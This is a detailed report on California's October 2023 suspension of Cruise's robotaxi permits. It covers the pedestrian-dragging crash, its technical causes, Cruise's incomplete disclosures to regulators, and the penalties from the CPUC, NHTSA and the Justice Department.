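# California's Suspension of Cruise's Driverless Permits, October 2023

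## Cruise's permits and the crash of October 2, 2023

On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the two permits that allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), to operate driverless cars in the state. Three weeks earlier, one of those cars had run over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the cars were unsafe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The suspension halted one of the two driverless taxi services then running in San Francisco, and GM later gave up the robotaxi business.

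Cruise began in San Francisco in 2013, and GM bought it in 2016. GM owned about 79 percent of Cruise's holding company at the time of the crash, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the state. Cruise opened a driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022. Its cars were small electric hatchbacks based on the Chevrolet Bolt.

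### The permit system

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether the cars may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver (a person at the wheel who can take over), testing without one, and deployment. A deployment permit allows commercial use, so a company can sell its technology outside a testing program (California DMV, 2021). Cruise and its competitor Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received deployment permits on September 30, 2021.

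The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for hire, so a robotaxi company also needs its authorization. The CPUC requires a company to have a DMV permit before it can receive that authorization (CPUC, 2023). If the DMV suspends the permit, the company's place in the CPUC's deployment program lapses automatically. The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023) restates this rule.

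The car in the October crash was operating under Cruise's deployment permit, as the California DMV (2023) noted when it suspended both that permit and the driverless testing permit. According to a summary of the rules by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, testing permits required companies to report every crash and every disengagement from automated mode, while deployment permits required neither.

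California has since tightened its permit requirements. According to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, rules that the DMV approved in April 2026 require 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles, along with a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The rules also let police cite companies for their cars' moving violations.

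### The August 2023 expansion

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to widen the authority of both Cruise and Waymo. Cruise could already give free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, but it could charge for them only in part of the city and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The vote let it charge anywhere in the city at any hour. John Reynolds, a former in-house lawyer at Cruise who had recused himself from such decisions for his first year on the commission, voted in favor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) questions whether the city could show why fares alone would bring more cars. That doubt is narrowly right about the legal change, but a company with paying customers at all hours has an obvious reason to grow, and the commission set no limit on the fleet.

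San Francisco's agencies had fought the request since the start of the year. They counted 92 unplanned stops reported through 911 calls between May 29 and December 31, 2022, a large majority of them by Cruise cars. Stalled cars had blocked buses and light rail. Cruise cars had also obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, run over a fire hose and driven into an emergency scene. The city wanted the commission to keep driverless taxis out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, complained that it was not her firefighters' job to "babysit their vehicles," as Hetzner reported in *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off* (2023). The commission also received 39 letters of support from business groups, technology associations and organizations of blind and disabled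 people who expected the cars to make travel easier.

The commission agreed that the incidents were "concerning" but approved the request, mainly because the DMV has authority over whether a car can technically drive safely and had already approved Cruise for the whole city at all hours. The commission would not second-guess that decision or give cities any of its own permitting power. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), however, describes the two agencies' authority as overlapping. In the city's view, the commission could have demanded proof of safety before allowing the expansion, and it kept the power to modify, suspend or revoke what it had granted.

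The city also estimated that Cruise cars had injury collisions much more often than human drivers. The commission rejected the estimate because it was based on six months of driving and about 790,000 miles, and because in three of the four collisions it counted, another road user had rear-ended the Cruise car. Four collisions are too few to support a rate, but the commission was also careless with the record. It wrote that no reported incident had caused bodily harm to passengers or the public, while an appendix to the same resolution lists a June 2022 collision between a driverless Cruise car and a speeding Toyota Prius, after which occupants of both vehicles were treated for minor injuries. Reynolds conceded in the CPUC press release that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

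On August 16 the city filed an 84-page motion asking the commission to pause the expansion. The next night a fire truck with its lights and siren on hit a Cruise car in the Tenderloin district and injured the car's passenger, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). The car had entered the intersection on a green light. Greg Dieterich, Cruise's general manager in the city, said that buildings had hidden the truck until it was very close, and that its path was harder to predict because it had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light. The car braked but could not avoid the collision. A second Cruise car, with no passenger, collided with another vehicle the same night.

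The DMV opened an investigation and asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The department said it could suspend or revoke the company's permits if it found an unreasonable risk to public safety.

### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a Cruise car with no one aboard was waiting at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, where it meets Market Street and becomes 5th Street. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver was in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars drove straight across Market toward the crosswalk on the far side. A woman stepped into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently trying to signal to oncoming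 traffic. The Nissan hit her, and she went over its hood and roof and fell into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The police cited both the driver and the pedestrian and judged the driver "most at fault."

The detailed record comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical causes and supplied with data. Cruise published a redacted version of Exponent's December 2023 report together with Quinn Emanuel's. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University combined the timelines in the two reports and read the two earliest speeds below off one of Exponent's graphs. Times count from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

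| Time | Event | Speed of Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane for the Nissan's | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 s | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
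| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | The software registers a degraded state | slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 mph |

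The Cruise car's perception system worked well until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It had tracked her for more than half a minute, and almost two seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The planning software checked only whether either path would cross the Cruise car's own, found that neither would, and did not consider what might happen if the Nissan struck her.

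The Cruise car's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her. The software last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, then issued a brake command in response to an unidentified object in the road ahead.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the car's software estimated how severe it had been, based partly on which side of the car was hit. A more severe collision called for an emergency stop, with the car staying where it was, and a less severe one called for an "outermost lane stop," in which the car pulls over toward the curb.

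The software located the impact using its tracking data from the instant before contact. By then the pedestrian was so low and so close that the car's lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) could detect only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and selected the pullover maneuver. Exponent identified this error as the root cause of the second movement.

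The car did not need to move, because it was already in the lane nearest the curb, with only a bike lane to its right. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a valid place to stop. Exponent counted the map error as a contributing cause. The software's error about the pedestrian's position also contributed to the harm, but its failure to keep identifying her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because it treated any object other than a vehicle the same way as a person after a collision.

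The car stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again, too briefly for anyone to intervene. Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and found it already pulling over. One of them later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps." The wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

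A check designed to detect mechanical faults ended the dragging. As her body resisted the car's motion, the traction control system recorded an event at 3.8 seconds, and the left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from that of the other wheels. At 5.8 seconds, this put the car into a degraded state, the software's category for a malfunctioning car, and it stopped three seconds later. Without the check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, a figure Koopman takes from the Quinn Emanuel report.

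Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the events of October 2. Koopman calls such a case a functional insufficiency, meaning that nothing broke but the design could not handle the situation.

### Cruise's defense and Exponent's findings

Cruise defended itself in an October 24 blog post, reproduced by CPUC analyst Kong (2023) in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*. Cruise described the crash as a hit-and-run by a human driver and wrote that, in its simulations, one of its own cars in the Nissan's place would have avoided the pedestrian. It said the Cruise car in the actual crash had responded to her within 460 milliseconds, "faster than most human drivers," and had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact." Cruise also acknowledged that the car had dragged her 20 feet, which the DMV accused the company of leaving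 out of its first briefing.

Cruise's figure for the reaction time is roughly right. By Exponent's figures, 0.53 seconds passed between the pedestrian's landing and the brake command, and the difference from Cruise's number may depend on when the timing starts. Exponent assumed that a human driver would be slower, needing 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, for a total of 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

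The claim that the car "braked aggressively" is harder to defend. The car sped up from 18.4 to 19.1 mph while the pedestrian lay in front of it. It had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her, and it braked hard only after the impact.

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact, and that a later request, if still earlier than the car's actual one, could have reduced the severity. Koopman takes the calculation as proof that there was time to stop, which is strictly true, but the software would have had to react with no delay because the pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before contact.

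A stronger criticism is that the Cruise car should have slowed when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. That impact was in view of the car's cameras about two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the second collision. A system that slowed whenever a vehicle hit someone in the next lane would have had those two seconds to act. Exponent wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even then, which seems hard to reconcile with its own stopping calculation.

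Koopman also faults the car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, before anyone was hurt, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. The software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. He thinks this may have breached the California Vehicle Code, under which a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk "shall reduce the speed of the vehicle" or take other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Whether it did is debatable, because the rule allows action other than slowing down. Either way, the acceleration left the car less time to react.

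None of Cruise's defenses applies to the car's second movement. On that point, Exponent wrote that an alert and attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation." The finding carries some weight because Cruise had hired Exponent, and the firm accepted much of Cruise's account of the first impact.

### The minimal risk condition

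Cruise said the car pulled over because it was trying to achieve a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle is designed to reach after a failure or crash. Cruise wrote in the post that California regulations required this, but it also listed "coming to an immediate stop" as one way to achieve it. By Cruise's own description, then, the rules did not require the car to move and left the choice of maneuver to the company's engineers.

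Koopman objects to using the concept itself as a design rule. The term comes from a standard by the engineering body SAE, which defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not require the lowest available risk, and the standard is explicitly not meant to set safety requirements. A car can therefore meet the definition by stopping at the curb, even if it drags someone there. After a collision, Koopman would forbid any movement until the software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, and he would have the car wait briefly for a remote operator. He also expects map errors to recur, so he thinks a single mislabeled lane edge should never be enough to set a car moving.

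Such a wait can block traffic, and San Francisco had complained all year about robotaxis stopped in the road. Koopman conjectures that publicity about stranded robotaxis pushed Cruise toward a design that cleared the lane quickly. Exponent confirmed that Cruise meant the maneuver to take the car "away from active traffic," but the published report redacts the company's detailed justification. Koopman thinks safety outweighs the disruption here, and he concludes more broadly that Cruise probably removed its safety drivers too early, since a person in the car would have noticed running someone over.

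Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. In January 2024 it announced that it had updated the software to correct the underlying problems, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

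## The October briefings and the DMV's suspension orders

Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed any regulator, but did not raise it with any of the officials they spoke to on October 3. Most of what is known about that day comes from a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for its clients, Cruise and GM, and that Cruise filed with the state. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It interviewed no one from the agencies, so its account of the meetings depends on Cruise employees' memories and messages.

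### What Cruise knew by the morning of October 3

A Cruise contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and photographed a trail of blood on the street. His pictures were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. The first employee known to have told colleagues that the car had moved again after stopping was Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, who worked it out from data the car had sent to the remote assistance center. At 3:45 a.m. he posted in Cruise's Slack channel for the crash, which then had 77 members, that the car "drives forward another 1-2 car lengths" after stopping. The writer Dan Luu transcribes the message in his notes on the report. A member asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, and Wood answered, "I believe so."

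More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m. and discussed the car's movement. At 6:28 a link appeared in the channel to the Full Video, a 45-second recording from nine cameras that shows both the impact and the dragging. The recording had been ready since 2:14, but Cruise's system alerted staff only after it had processed all the car's data.

Senior leaders met at 6:45 and decided not to correct the company's press statement. One employee wrote that they were leaning toward sharing nothing more "unless we're backed into a corner." Well into the afternoon, communications staff told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, although they knew by then that this was false.

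The leaders were preoccupied with the early headlines, which blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. At 6:25 a.m. Gil West, the chief operating officer, told Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and five other leaders that the Cruise car had moved one to two car lengths. In reply, Vogt suggested simulating a Cruise car in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful," according to Luu.

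By then Cruise had several videos of the crash, and it made another for the DMV ten days later.

| Video | Ready | What it shows | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds, nine cameras | Oct. 2, 9:32 p.m. | The Nissan hits the pedestrian and throws her into the Cruise car's path; no pullover | Given to police that night |
| 21 seconds, four cameras | Oct. 2, 10:04 p.m. | A slowed version of the 14-second video | Shown to journalists |
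| 4 seconds, one camera | Oct. 3, 1:06 a.m. | Only the Nissan's impact | Vogt's own cut; no evidence that regulators saw it |
| 12 seconds, nine cameras | Oct. 3, 3:21 a.m. | Ends before the Cruise car hits the pedestrian | Linked in the agenda for the DMV briefing |
| 45 seconds, nine cameras (the Full Video) | Oct. 3, 2:14 a.m. | Both impacts and the dragging | Sent to NHTSA on Oct. 3 and the DMV on Oct. 13 |
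| About 9 minutes, six cameras | Oct. 13 | From a minute before the crash to the rescue, without the lower front cameras | Shown to the DMV on Oct. 13 |

### The briefings of October 3

Cruise followed the same plan in each meeting. An employee summarized the crash, Wood shared the Full Video from his home computer, and the team waited for questions. Employees called this letting the video "speak for itself."

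Cruise briefed the mayor's office first. Quinn Emanuel gives the meeting time as 9:05 a.m. in one place and 10:05 in another. The later time is more likely, because at 9:05 Wood was preparing for the next briefing. He and Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs, played the video twice for the mayor's transportation adviser over a poor connection. Raman said the adviser noticed the car moving again but did not ask about dragging. Raman also said she learned of the movement only from this viewing, although she is on the attendance list for the 6:00 a.m. meeting. She did not ask Wood to explain it.

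At 10:30 Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In the preparatory meeting, Alicia Fenrick, Cruise's deputy general counsel, had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly." The team had drafted an answer about why the car moved. It had also chosen the Full Video over the 14-second one so that no one could accuse Cruise of "hiding the ball."

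But the video kept freezing or going blank. At least two attendees said that Wood stopped it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Neither NHTSA nor Cruise brought up the movement. During a discussion of whether the car could detect someone trapped beneath it, either Wood or an NHTSA official remarked that nobody would want the car to move while a person was under it. No one from Cruise said that the car had done that. Cruise sent NHTSA the Full Video at 1:40 p.m., after the agency supplied an upload link.

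The DMV briefing began at 11:30. Steve Gordon, the department's director, attended in person at Cruise's offices with Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, and David Estrada, its senior vice president of government affairs. Eight officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol joined remotely. Three hours earlier, Estrada had emailed Gordon a summary of the crash that left out the movement. The Cruise team had not discussed the movement while preparing for the meeting either, although Fenrick and Wood were both taking part.

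Wood played a video more than once, and again no one from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Wood and Raman recalled Wood saying that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition." A colleague's notes from the meeting do not include the remark, and even if he made it, the officials would not have learned from it that a person was under the car.

At 12:13 p.m., minutes after the meeting ended, Fenrick wrote to Raman that no regulator had "really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian." Cruise's engineers presented a full analysis of the vehicle's movement to company leaders at 12:05 and 12:40. No one contacted the DMV afterward to correct its understanding.

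Around 12:30, Jose Alvarado, a government affairs manager who had attended the DMV briefing, called Kong, the CPUC's lead analyst for autonomous vehicles. Both agree that he did not mention the dragging. Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he offered to show Kong the video and that she declined, but Kong declared under penalty of perjury that he neither showed it nor offered to. She also recalled him saying that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance.

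Quinn Emanuel found some support for Alvarado in Cruise's internal messages. On October 10 Raman wrote that Cruise had offered the CPUC the video but had not shown it. But Raman had not been on the call, and by October 24 she was asking Alvarado whether Cruise had shared the video with the commission. Her October 10 message suggests that Alvarado was giving the same account before the dispute became public, but it is not independent evidence of what he told Kong. The commission received the Full Video on October 19, in response to a formal request. Cruise's written answer mentioned the pullover but did not say that a person was under the car.

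At 3:30 p.m. Cruise briefed San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department, and this time the connection worked. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Wood replayed the video up to half a dozen times. One official asked if they were seeing that "this car moves with the woman underneath it," and Cruise confirmed it. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never watched the Full Video before, and one of them called the second movement "very obvious."

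### How the DMV obtained the Full Video

The DMV learned of the movement from NHTSA, a department spokesperson told CalMatters (2023). On October 6, Forbes had also published a city politician's account of the dragging. On October 10, the DMV asked Cruise to submit footage from nine cameras by midnight. The footage was to run from 60 seconds before the car touched the pedestrian until police told the remote operator to disable the car. Cruise employees raised legal concerns, and the company withheld the footage until it could present it in a meeting.

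At that meeting, on October 13, Wood showed the nine-minute video, which used six cameras instead of nine and left out the clearest views of the impact and the pullover. A DMV official reportedly asked, "This is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" Cruise uploaded the Full Video at 12:19 p.m. that day.

Three days later, at a meeting scheduled for other business, DMV and Highway Patrol officials said Cruise had not shown them the Full Video on October 3. According to Cruise employees, one DMV official said the company had "misled" them, and a Highway Patrol official said Cruise had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts. Raman and Alvarado called their contacts that evening and ended the calls believing they had repaired the relationship.

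On October 23 a political consultant warned Raman that the DMV was angry about the video and considering revoking Cruise's permit. Estrada called Gordon the next morning, and Vogt joined to ask for another way to settle the matter, an appeal he later described as a "Hail Mary." The DMV emailed Cruise its decision at 10:28 a.m.

### The two suspension orders

The DMV issued a separate order for each permit, and both give the same facts. They describe the crash and the pullover, then state that the next day Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the car's first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement.

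Each order rests on one ground about the safety of the cars and another about disclosure. For the deployment permit, the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) cites two provisions in Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations:

- Section 228.20(b)(6) applies when the department determines, from the vehicles' performance, that they are not safe for the public's operation. The DMV reasoned that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, and that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved.
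- Section 228.20(b)(3) applies when a manufacturer has misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. Here the DMV relied on Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover on October 3, which it said hindered its ability to evaluate the cars and put the public at risk.

Different provisions govern the driverless testing permit:

- Section 227.42(c) says the department "shall" suspend or revoke a permit at once if a manufacturer's practice makes that necessary for the safety of people on public roads. The crash had happened under the deployment permit, but the California DMV (2023) reasoned that the car's behavior raised the same concern about Cruise's driverless test cars.
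- Section 227.42(b)(5) covers any act or omission by a manufacturer that makes its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV again cited the failure to disclose the pullover.

The safety ground in each order depends only on what the car did, so it would stand even if Cruise had told the DMV everything on October 3. The evidence for it is also stronger than the evidence for the other ground, because Cruise never denied the car's movement and Exponent later traced it to a software error in the car. The department's cautious wording ("may lack") suited an inference from a single crash.

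The DMV's stated reason that Cruise "failed to disclose" the pullover depends less on the disputed video than Cruise's public response implied, because Cruise's staff concede that they never mentioned the pullover. The deployment rule uses the word "misrepresented," and Cruise might have argued that silence does not qualify. That argument would have been harder to make about the testing permit, since the testing rule expressly covers omissions.

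It is less certain that the DMV would have acted as it did over safety alone. The department had the Full Video for 11 days before it suspended the permits, and the complaints Cruise employees reported from its officials during that time were largely about disclosure.

The California DMV set no end date for the suspensions, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. To get the permits back, the company had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies that led to the suspensions. The department sent eight requests for information. It asked for an analysis of the crash's root cause, evidence that any changes had been tested, and revised safety procedures and training for encounters with vulnerable road users. Cruise also had to analyze whether the car's movement after its first stop posed an unreasonable risk, and to hand over everything it provided for NHTSA's investigation.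 In the other two requests, the department asked why Cruise had not initially shared complete and unedited data, and what it had changed so that it would do so in future.

### Cruise's response and the hearing it did not seek

Cruise published its blog post about the crash at 10:49 a.m., 21 minutes after the orders arrived. In the post, Cruise claimed that shortly after the crash it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video."

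The claim that Cruise had proactively shared the video was untrue for the CPUC, even by Cruise's own account. In a Slack exchange that began at 9:51 that morning, Raman asked Alvarado whether Cruise had proactively shared it with the commission. He replied, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer." NHTSA received the video within a day, but at the agency's request.

Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the deployment permit and 60 days for the testing permit. For the deployment permit, the DMV had to hold the hearing within 21 days of a written request. A request would not have put either suspension on hold.

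Cruise appears not to have requested either hearing. *Cruise Control*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes the five-day window and reports that Cruise "instead" paused its driverless cars nationwide. Quinn Emanuel finished its report a month after the longer deadline expired, and its account of Cruise's dealings with the DMV includes no request for a hearing.

Messages between Cruise's leaders suggest why the company may have held back. Estrada wrote on October 24 that Cruise would stand by its claim to have provided the full video "if it's a fight." Bleich replied that this would be "a difficult fight to win," because the DMV and the Highway Patrol had credibility and no one would trust Cruise employees. He proposed hiring an outside firm. Estrada agreed and insisted, "we have proof." Cruise engaged Quinn Emanuel the next day. The hearing process would not have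 favored Cruise either. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, the department's director or an officer he appoints from its staff conducts the hearing, and Gordon, the director, had attended the disputed briefing.

### Which video the DMV saw

Cruise maintained publicly that it had shown the DMV the complete video several times on October 3. The DMV stood by its orders. The Highway Patrol, whose officials had also attended the briefing, told CalMatters that it agreed with the facts in the orders.

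Quinn Emanuel concluded that the weight of the evidence indicated Wood had played the Full Video, but that connection problems had quite likely kept officials from seeing the dragging. Most of the Cruise attendees who remembered which video Wood played said it was the Full Video. One instead shared the DMV's recollection. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and confirmed that he had the Full Video at the time and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not tell which version he played.

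The two sides' accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The DMV remembered footage that ran to the Cruise car's first stop. The 12-second video in the meeting's agenda ends earlier, before the car hits the pedestrian, but the Full Video would fit the DMV's description if it froze or paused at that stop. A Cruise lawyer reported that the video had "cut out before the vehicle started moving again" at the NHTSA briefing an hour earlier. Wood also apologized to Raman for "bandwidth issues" right after the DMV meeting.

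Some Cruise employees offered another explanation, that the whole video played but shocked officials looked away. This is possible, but only if everyone from two agencies missed a movement that city officials spotted that same afternoon. The DMV official's question on October 13 about the "9 camera view" does not establish whether the whole video played, because the 14-second and 12-second videos also showed nine cameras.

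The DMV's own records might help, but the department withheld its videos, emails and reports on the crash when the journalist Koebler requested them in *Cruise incident (Department of Motor Vehicles)* (2023). It said they were investigatory files compiled for licensing purposes.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The firm thought it implausible that Cruise would send the Full Video to NHTSA and show it to city agencies on the same day it was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. Messages from before the briefings support this, showing that the team preparing for NHTSA expected questions about the movement and drafted an answer.

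The finding is less convincing for the period after the DMV meeting. Fenrick's message shows that a senior lawyer knew the regulators had missed the movement. Employees also recalled hearing that a colleague from the meeting had expressed relief, saying something like "we dodged a bullet." Quinn Emanuel answered that relief "does not establish intent to deceive in the first instance." That is fair, but it does not explain why people who had noticed the DMV's misunderstanding did not correct it. Cruise did not give the department the Full Video until ten days after the meeting, when the department had already asked for it.

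The law firm instead blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. No one was in charge of disclosure. Different employees attended each briefing, some without having seen the Full Video, and senior lawyers left the presentation to an engineer with an unreliable connection. Bleich said he entered and left the DMV meeting without knowing that the car had dragged anyone.

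Luu argues that the conduct the report condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most. That may help explain how the employees saw their duties, but a company that needs a regulator's permit to operate has obligations that most software firms do not. In a January 2024 statement, Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the pedestrian's injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public.

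## State and federal penalties, December 2023 to November 2024

Between June and November 2024, Cruise accepted penalties totaling about $2.1 million from three authorities. The penalties were for what Cruise had told officials about the crash or left out, not for the crash itself.

| Authority | Conduct | Payment | Continuing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC, June 2024 | Withholding information about the crash for 15 days | $112,500 | Crash and stoppage reports |
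| NHTSA, September 2024 | Leaving the dragging out of two crash reports | $1.5 million | Regular reports and meetings for two years, extendable by one |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | Giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation | $500,000 | Cooperation, a safety compliance program and annual reports for three years |

### The CPUC's case

The DMV's orders of October 24 automatically suspended Cruise's authority from the CPUC to carry passengers in driverless cars. On December 1, 2023, the commission opened its own case. Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner assigned to its robotaxi proceeding, and Robert Mason, an administrative law judge, ordered Cruise to show why the commission should not penalize it. They noted that the commission could itself suspend or revoke Cruise's authority, even if the DMV restored the permits.

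The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) rests mainly on two duties. Rule 1.1 of the commission's procedural rules forbids anyone doing business with the commission to mislead it or its staff. A company can break the rule without intending to, and leaving out an essential fact can be enough. A 2020 commission decision also requires robotaxi companies to send the commission every report that DMV regulations require, at the same time as they send it to the DMV.

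The case under Rule 1.1 was strong, because Kong and Alvarado agreed that he had not mentioned the dragging when he called her on October 3. The reporting charge was weaker. Shiroma and Mason reasoned that the DMV had found Cruise's disclosure inadequate, so Cruise must also have breached the commission's reporting requirement. But the DMV provision they cited covers conduct that makes vehicle testing unreasonably risky, and does not itself require a report.

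Shiroma and Mason counted 15 days in which Cruise withheld information, from Alvarado's call to October 18, the day before Cruise handed over the Full Video. Commission staff had asked for video on October 5. Six days later, the DMV told them it was also trying to get a longer recording. The order also accused Cruise of misleading the public in its October 24 blog post.

The possible fine depended on which part of California's Public Utilities Code the commission applied. One section allows up to $100,000 for each offense, and another makes every day of a continuing violation a separate offense, so 15 days could have cost Cruise $1.5 million, the figure given in *GM’s Mary Barra set on ‘righting the ship’ at Cruise* (Liedtke, 2023). A section for passenger carriers allows only $7,500, or $112,500 over 15 days, as an alternative to suspending or revoking the carrier's permit. Cruise could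 have argued against the larger figure because the $100,000 section covers public utilities and applies only where the law provides no other penalty.

### From $75,000 to $112,500

On January 5, 2024, Cruise asked the commission to send the case to mediation and offered to pay $75,000. It gave no basis for the sum, which equals 15 days at $5,000, the maximum fine under another section of the code. In its offer, Cruise (2024) acknowledged only that its representatives' actions had "raised concerns" about whether it had given the commission accurate, complete and timely information. It said that nine employees had left after an initial review, including leaders of its legal and government affairs teams, and that the chief executive and chief product officer had also left.

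Cruise also offered to send the commission more data:

- copies of the crash reports it filed with NHTSA for collisions in California
- reports modeled on the DMV's crash form for its commercially deployed cars, which did not have to file that form
- monthly reports of cars that had stopped in a minimal risk condition and blocked a lane or stood near rail tracks until staff retrieved them
- its answers to the DMV's questions about getting its permits back

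Much of the reporting Cruise offered in its settlement was a smaller concession than it appeared, because commission staff had proposed similar rules in May 2023, months before the crash. Staff wanted all companies in the deployment program to file crash reports modeled on the DMV's form, and robotaxi companies to report every minimal risk condition. According to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Cruise had asked the commission to accept copies of its NHTSA crash reports instead and to require stoppage reports only for cars that needed manual retrieval. Its settlement offer included the DMV-style crash reports but still limited stoppage reports to manual retrievals.

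Mason refused mediation a week later. He wrote in the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024) that Cruise was the only party to the case and would be "negotiating against and with itself." He told the company to file a motion for approval of its settlement, attach the Quinn Emanuel report, and explain why it should not pay $112,500 or some other amount under the broader penalty sections.

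When Mason returned to the $112,500 figure at a hearing on February 6, Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, immediately agreed to it "in order to put this matter behind us," according to Local News Matters. Glidden argued that the new data reports were "proactive" because Cruise had offered them before the commission asked. Mason did not seem persuaded, and he rejected Cruise's argument that a settlement would avoid long and costly litigation, saying, "I think the facts are pretty much straightforward."

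San Francisco opposed the settlement. In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024), the city argued that the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports were inaccurate and incomplete, and that the commission should not rely solely on accounts Cruise had paid for. It asked the commission to gather more evidence or hold the full hearing. It also asked for standards on handing over complete video and audio, and for an acknowledgment of what had happened, which the January offer lacked.

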